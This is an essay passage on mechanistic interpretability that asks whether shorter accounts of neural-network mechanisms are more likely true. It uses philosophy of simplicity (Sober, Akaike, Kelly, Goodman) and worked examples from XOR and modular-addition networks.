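| Addition in language models | Carrying, as at school | Parallel pathways for size and last digit | Attribution graphs | Nobody has measured it |

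We can't infer from these cases how often simple accounts are right in general, because researchers picked the tasks for being solvable. Mathematicians already had compact descriptions of all of them. Apart from the language models, each network learned one task, and the researchers could run it on every possible input. Researchers would have been much less likely to publish a named algorithm for a network with a complicated mechanism.

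Within each study, too, the detailed findings cover only some of the networks. Zhong and colleagues compared the clock and pizza algorithms only in networks whose embeddings were nearly perfect circles. These were 34% of their one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and they left most of these networks for later work. Yip and colleagues checked their rectangles in detail on the 100 of 151 networks whose units had matching input and output frequencies. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of their networks.

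## Is simplicity a sign of truth, or of what people can easily state?

The solved cases are too few and too carefully chosen to show whether short accounts of networks tend to be true. Philosophers have asked the same question about scientific theories in general. Some argue that simple theories are more probable, while others claim only that they predict better or are sensible to try first. A network is a good place to check these claims because we can see and change everything inside it.

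### One cause or two

The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that parsimony bears on truth only under certain conditions, which depend on the subject. Suppose two units in a network are both on for the same 5 of 20 inputs and off for the other 15. One source earlier in the network may drive them both, or they may be separate detectors. If separate detectors each came on at random for a quarter of inputs, they would agree on any one input 62.5% of the time, and on all 20 about once in 12,000 times. With a single source they always agree, so the match favours the single source by about 12,000 to 1.

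But detectors in a trained network don't come on at random. For example, recognising questions helps with many tasks, so training might well produce two question detectors. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree on all 20 inputs about 14% of the time, and the odds in favour of a single detector fall to 7 to 1. If neither makes mistakes, the odds are even. We compared one cause with two in every case, so the odds changed only because we changed our assumption about how separate detectors arise.

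Networks often violate the assumption that makes parsimony favor a common source for parts that behave alike. GPT-2 small has backup heads that do the same job as its main name mover heads, so similar behavior need not come from a common source. Instead of relying on probability, we can overwrite the supposed source and see whether both parts change.

### Fewer adjustable numbers

Malcolm Forster and Sober argue that theories with fewer adjustable parameters predict better. The argument draws on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. For large samples, and a new batch of data as big as the old one,

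$$\text{expected log-likelihood of new data} \approx \log P(D \mid \hat w, H) - k$$

where $\hat w$ is the best-fitting setting of the $k$ adjustable parameters. Each parameter lets the hypothesis fit accidents of the old data, which makes the fit look too good and the predictions slightly worse. In bits, the penalty is 1.44 per parameter.

For the explanation that predicted 18 of 20 interventions correctly, a fixed success rate of 0.95 fits the results 0.6 bits worse than a free rate, set to the observed 0.9. That gap is smaller than the 1.44-bit penalty for a free rate, so we would expect the fixed rate to predict better. With 180 successes in 200, the gap grows to 6 bits, and we would expect the free rate to predict better.

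The fixed rate can predict better than an estimated one even when it is false. If the true rate is 0.9, assuming 0.95 loses 0.60 bits over 20 new interventions. Estimating the rate from 20 earlier ones loses about 0.72 bits on average, by the same large-sample approximation, which is rough with so few. A researcher who only wants good predictions should choose the false hypothesis here. The argument therefore supports simple hypotheses as predictors, but gives much less reason to think they are true.

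For networks, this argument applies best to alignment maps, since researchers fit these to a limited number of swaps and the map may fit accidental features of those swaps. But the number of parameters, $k$, is hard to determine, because only a small share of a rotation's parameters may affect the swaps. Testing the fitted map on fresh swaps is easier than deciding how many parameters to count. The argument also doesn't help choose between two algorithms with nothing to adjust, such as "lone 1" and "at least one, but not both" in the XOR network.

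### Changing one's mind less often

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends the preference for simple theories as a good strategy. He shows that it reduces changes of mind on the way to the truth, but he doesn't show that the simple theory is true.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many separate routes in a network lead to the right answer. Any experiment might reveal another route, and in a large network she can never run enough experiments to be sure that none remains. She always reports the number of routes found so far. If there are two, she says "one" after finding the first and changes her answer once, when she finds the second.

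A bolder researcher says "two" after finding one route. If further experiments keep finding no second route, he must eventually change his answer to "one", because otherwise he would stay wrong forever about a network that has only one. If the second route then turns up, he has changed his answer twice. If it turns up early, he never has to change his answer and does better than the cautious researcher, whose strategy is better only in the worst case.

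Someone who looked for the simplest explanation of the indirect-object circuit would have named only the main name mover heads, until ablating them exposed the backup heads. Starting with the simplest explanation is a reasonable way to do research, but here the first answer would have been wrong.

### Short in which language?

Every emerald observed so far has been green. Each is also "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are either green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. "All emeralds are grue" fits every emerald seen so far and is as short as "all emeralds are green", but it predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "green" is the simpler word, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to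 mention the date to define "green".

Something similar happens when we describe a unit in a network. Suppose the unit has three inputs, each on or off, and we have tested five of the eight combinations. The unit was off when no inputs were on, off when exactly two were on, and on when all three were. The unit could come on only when all three inputs are on, or whenever an odd number are. The table shows how many basic operations each account takes in three languages.

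| Basic operations | "All three are on" | "An odd number are on" |
|---|---|---|
| And, or, not | 2 | 8 |
| ReLU units | 1 | 3 |
| Products of inputs | 8 | 2 |

For the ReLU row, let $s$ be the number of inputs that are on. One unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$, is enough for "all three", while "an odd number" takes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$$

For the last row, we can write each input as $z = -1$ when it is on and $z = 1$ when it is off. Then "an odd number" is $(1 - z_1z_2z_3)/2$, which has two terms, and "all three" is $(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)/8$, which has eight terms when multiplied out. Products of the $z$'s are a kind of Fourier term for on/off inputs, as waves are for numbers on a circle.

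The two accounts give opposite answers for the three combinations we haven't tested, where exactly one input is on. Choosing the shorter account will lead someone who thinks in logic gates to predict "off" and someone who thinks in products to predict "on". With ten inputs, the rule "all ten are on" takes 9 gates or 1,024 terms, while "an odd number are on" takes 36 gates or 2 terms. The invariance theorem doesn't help with accounts this short.

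We could use ReLU units as the basic operations, since the network consists of them. That is sensible for a unit with three inputs. But describing a whole network unit by unit is close to listing its weights, and a shorter description needs larger building blocks, which we have to choose. The right blocks are not obvious beforehand. Modular multiplication, for example, looked complicated to researchers until they described it in terms of exponents.

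Making the language as small as possible doesn't help either. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, discuss the Sheffer stroke, a single logical operation meaning "not both" that can replace "and", "or", "not" and the rest. With it, a single axiom is enough for all of propositional logic. But nearly everything one wants to say becomes longer. "A or B" takes three strokes, and "A if and only if B" takes eleven in the version they print.

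Larger building blocks also change what an account claims. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the other gets each remainder in a single step. For 48 and 18, the first needs five subtractions and the second needs three remainders. The remainder version is shorter to write down. Every program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder. The reverse is not true, because a program can get remainders in other ways.

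The shorter account is therefore true of more programs, because it doesn't specify how the program finds the remainder. Brevity and truth go together in this comparison only because the shorter account is less specific than the longer one. The general template for modular addition covers both clock and pizza networks for the same reason.

### Three measures under one name

*Evaluating Explanations* counts simplicity among several explanatory virtues, which it defines as reliable indicators of truth. It distinguishes these virtues from explanatory values, the properties that scientists in fact prize. Scientists' preference for short explanations makes shortness a value, but showing that it is also a virtue takes a separate argument. For that argument, the paper cites work by the philosopher Samuel Schindler.

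It divides simplicity into three measures. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness is the explanation's description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. In the table, each weight takes 8 bits to write out.

| Account | Entities | Bits when written out | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
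| One component with 1,000 patternless weights | 1 | 8,000 | about 8,000 bits |
| One component whose 1,000 weights follow a sine wave | 1 | 8,000 | a few hundred bits |
| Ten components with one weight each | 10 | 80 | about 80 bits |

The ten components rank last by parsimony and first by the other two measures. Only the length of the shortest program distinguishes the sine wave from the patternless weights. According to the framework, parsimony treats intricate and trivial objects alike, it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question. Because the three measures often favor different accounts, they can't all be reliable indicators of truth.

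Another virtue in the framework, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation has it if no small edit improves

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the complexity of explanation $E$. This catches accounts that survive by adding exceptions, because each exception has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the length. But $k$ is a measure of complexity too, so whether an exception is worth adding depends on the language again. The framework's measure of fruitfulness has no such term. It is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when they proposed it.

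### Optimism about what people can understand

If a network's true mechanism consists of concepts that no person could grasp, then every account people can state is false or incomplete, and choosing the simplest will not help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if the network relies on it and nobody could translate it into terms a person understands. They call the hope that such cases are rare the principle of explanatory optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity. In the weak version, they can understand most of it.

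Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either version is true. They present the principle as a conjecture on which the field depends, and ask others to formalise and prove it, since nobody has yet defined the class or "most". They also say that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and on what the reader wants to do with it, but they judge faithfulness separately, by how well an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations.

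The solved cases give the principle some support. Researchers studying networks that multiply did not look for exponents first, but they could learn to see the networks in those terms. However, the principle does not imply that the true account is short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people unlimited time, memory aids and good explanations, so a network whose full account ran to a million pages could satisfy it.

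### A code fitted to the reader

Gauderis and colleagues use the weak principle to connect short descriptions with legible ones. Representation complexity, the part of their description length that a program can calculate, depends on a code. Every code corresponds to a probability distribution, so a researcher can choose the distribution first. Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving high probability to the kinds of model people are likely to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Ideally, a more probable model is never harder to interpret. Any redrawing that shortens the description then leaves the model at least as easy to interpret, and the parsimony criterion holds automatically.

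The shortest description of a network can depend on what people find easy to follow. Suppose a panel ranks eight drawings of one network, all of which compute the same outputs, from easiest to hardest to follow. If we give the easiest drawing the codeword 0, the next 10, the next 110, and so on, the easiest drawing has the shortest description. A panel with different training might rank the drawings differently, and the shortest description would then change even though the network stayed the same.

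Gauderis and colleagues don't assume in any of their formal results that explanatory optimism is true, and they say the code only makes compressibility track interpretability. They also say that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, the search for a shorter drawing will fail and so reveal this. I doubt the failure would be so clear. A search can also fail because the method is poor, and a code based on a ranking gives its one-bit codeword to the easiest of eight drawings even if nobody can follow any of them. The code is useful for finding drawings that people can read, but if shorter drawings are more readable under it, that is no evidence that brevity and readability go together in networks.

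### Why people want short accounts

People could go on preferring short explanations even if shortness had nothing to do with truth. Queloz and Beckmann propose that four pressures shape human understanding. People have to be able to predict with it, store it in memory and work with it, show others that they have it, and pass it on through conversation and teaching. Only the pressure to predict comes from the subject matter. The other three would favour small sets of principles in any domain.

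To express this, they put a weight $\lambda$ on the length of the model:

$$L(D \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$$

Ordinary minimum description length has $\lambda = 1$, but someone who also has to remember and teach the model may use a larger value. The 40-bit account A makes some errors, and the 300-bit account B makes none. B has the shorter total after about 920 inputs with $\lambda = 1$, and after about 2,700 with $\lambda = 3$. Between 920 and 2,700 inputs, someone who uses $\lambda = 3$ to get a teachable account will choose A, though B is exact and has the shorter total at $\lambda = 1$.

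The psychologist Tania Lombrozo's 2007 work and later studies suggest that people also overrate explanations with few causes. This bias is harder to notice than a weight $\lambda$ that someone has chosen, because an overrated explanation feels probable. The psychologist Bob Rehder adds that explaining something leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. Someone explaining a network to colleagues faces the same risk, and the exceptions may be evidence of the network's other mechanisms.

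Queloz and Beckmann don't conclude that compression is merely convenient. Johannes Kepler could reduce Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three short laws because the laws captured how planets move, and they also predicted new positions. A stenographer could have shortened the same records by using shorthand, which exploits a real pattern in the notation, but would have learned nothing about planets.

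Compressed networks raise the same question. A file compressor can shrink a stored network somewhat because many weights are of similar size and so share their leading bits, a pattern that comes from how computers write numbers. A drop in some general measure of weight complexity during training could reflect structure in the computation, in the layout of the weights, or in both. We can tell these apart by checking what else the pattern predicts. Kepler's laws predicted the future positions of Venus, and a good account of a mechanism should predict what happens when we change the network.

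### Does a short true account exist?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) disputes the assumption behind all these preferences. The weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes, and the essay considers it unlikely that anyone could condense such a model's behaviour into a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If someone could, it argues, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, and a summary that omits them is least reliable where the risks are greatest.

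The comparison of sizes is weaker than it looks. Networks can be far larger than their task requires, as the XOR networks were, so a large file need not contain a complicated mechanism. Stored facts also take up space without adding steps to the mechanism. A telephone directory with a million entries is a large file, but one sentence can explain how to look up a name in it. If a language model works partly like a directory, the account of how it retrieves facts could be short even though the list of facts is very long.

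The essay's point about unusual cases is stronger. The essay describes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of units involved in one task. When they changed the format of the question slightly, the units accounted for less of the performance. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues also supports this point, since it needed hundreds of thousands of numbers to describe the weights used for a single token and still lost accuracy. A simpler computation may underlie those numbers, but nobody has written one down.

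Seiller makes the doubt mathematical. He calls an algorithm succinct if it is much shorter than the program that carries it out, so that its size becomes a vanishing fraction of the program's size as programs grow. He then states that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero. The reason is a counting argument. There are about $2^n$ programs that are $n$ bits long, but fewer than $2^{m+1}$ descriptions of at most $m$ bits. If each description yields one program, at most a share of

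$$2^{\,m+1-n}$$

of the programs can have one. For programs of 1,000 bits and descriptions of up to 100, that is $2^{-899}$. Seiller infers that we shouldn't expect a succinct algorithm for a generic setting of a network's weights.

Trained networks are not generic, since training selects weights that do something useful. Seiller suggests that if a network has a succinct algorithm, that algorithm should be recoverable from the training data. Some small networks do have short algorithms, including those that learned modular addition. Whether language models also have them is an open question.

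The theorem also concerns a stricter kind of description than researchers look for. Its count works only if a description determines every bit of the program, which is why Seiller pairs the algorithm with a fixed procedure for turning it into the program. His own definition of carrying out an algorithm is looser, because a program may fill in each step in any way. Read literally, it lets every program carry out a one-step algorithm whose only step is the whole program. Accounts of mechanisms constrain a program more than this definition does, but they don't determine every bit. A network can therefore have a simple mechanism even if its weights are incompressible. For example, if random digits were added to the far decimal places of every weight in the two-unit XOR network, no short description would reproduce the weights, but "detects a lone 1" would be as true as before.

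A short, exact description of a network can also fail to explain how it works. A small network that learned modular addition can be described exactly by its training program and random seed, and the program is short because one line of code can generate the training data. Anyone who runs that program in the same way will get every weight right, but will learn nothing from it about the clocks or circles used to explain how the network adds.

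Gauderis and colleagues cite a more hopeful theorem from approximation theory. Deep networks of reasonable size can efficiently approximate any function that breaks down into pieces with few inputs each, as long as the number of pieces grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. This class includes every function a computer can calculate efficiently. But the number of pieces may still be in the billions, and the theorem covers only what networks could compute in this way. A trained network may use a complicated method for a function even when a simpler one exists.

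### Observations that would tell them apart

An account that is merely easy to state should do worse than a true one in a new kind of experiment. In the four-unit XOR network, "at least one, but not both" predicted 94% of the swaps of a single variable, and "lone 1" predicted 81%. Setting two units at a time to zero, for all six pairs and all four inputs, gives 24 new trials. If we assume that the units each account leaves out don't matter, "at least one, but not both" predicts 20 of these correctly (83%), and "lone 1" predicts 18 (75%). Both scores fall because each account covers only one of two routes. More single-variable swaps would not have shown this as clearly.

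So the unseen interventions should differ in kind from those used to build the account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ without limit in their predictions on unseen data. It also argues that people who believe a network runs one true algorithm may be right, but still need evidence that singles it out.

Explanations can also be tested by the mistakes they predict. The shortest account of a network that adds well is "it adds", which predicts no mistakes. An account of the mechanism should predict which sums the network is most likely to get wrong. The pizza formula predicts errors on pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. The trained networks did better on these pairs than the formula predicts, because of the correction that it leaves out.

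Researchers should also run each method on networks that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several such controls, including networks with random weights, networks with one block reset, and copies in which a random rotation scrambles one layer's activations. A short explanation that scores as well on these controls as on the real network gets its score from the method. Twenty controls are enough for a basic test, because the real network would outscore all of them by luck only 1 time in 21, or just under 5%.

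None of these tests isolates simplicity itself. To do so, researchers would need many accounts of many networks, grouped so that the accounts in each group predict a first set of interventions equally well. They would record the length of each account in several languages, such as logic gates, ReLU units and Fourier terms, and ask people who don't know the scores to rate how easy it is to follow. Then they would test all the accounts on a new kind of intervention. If the shorter account in a group usually predicted better, whichever language was used to measure length, and even among accounts that people found equally easy, brevity would be a sign of truth in those networks. If only the ratings were linked to better predictions, explanatory optimism would have some support and counting bits would not. If the accounts rated easiest predicted no better than the rest, their appeal would depend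 on the reader rather than on how accurate they are.
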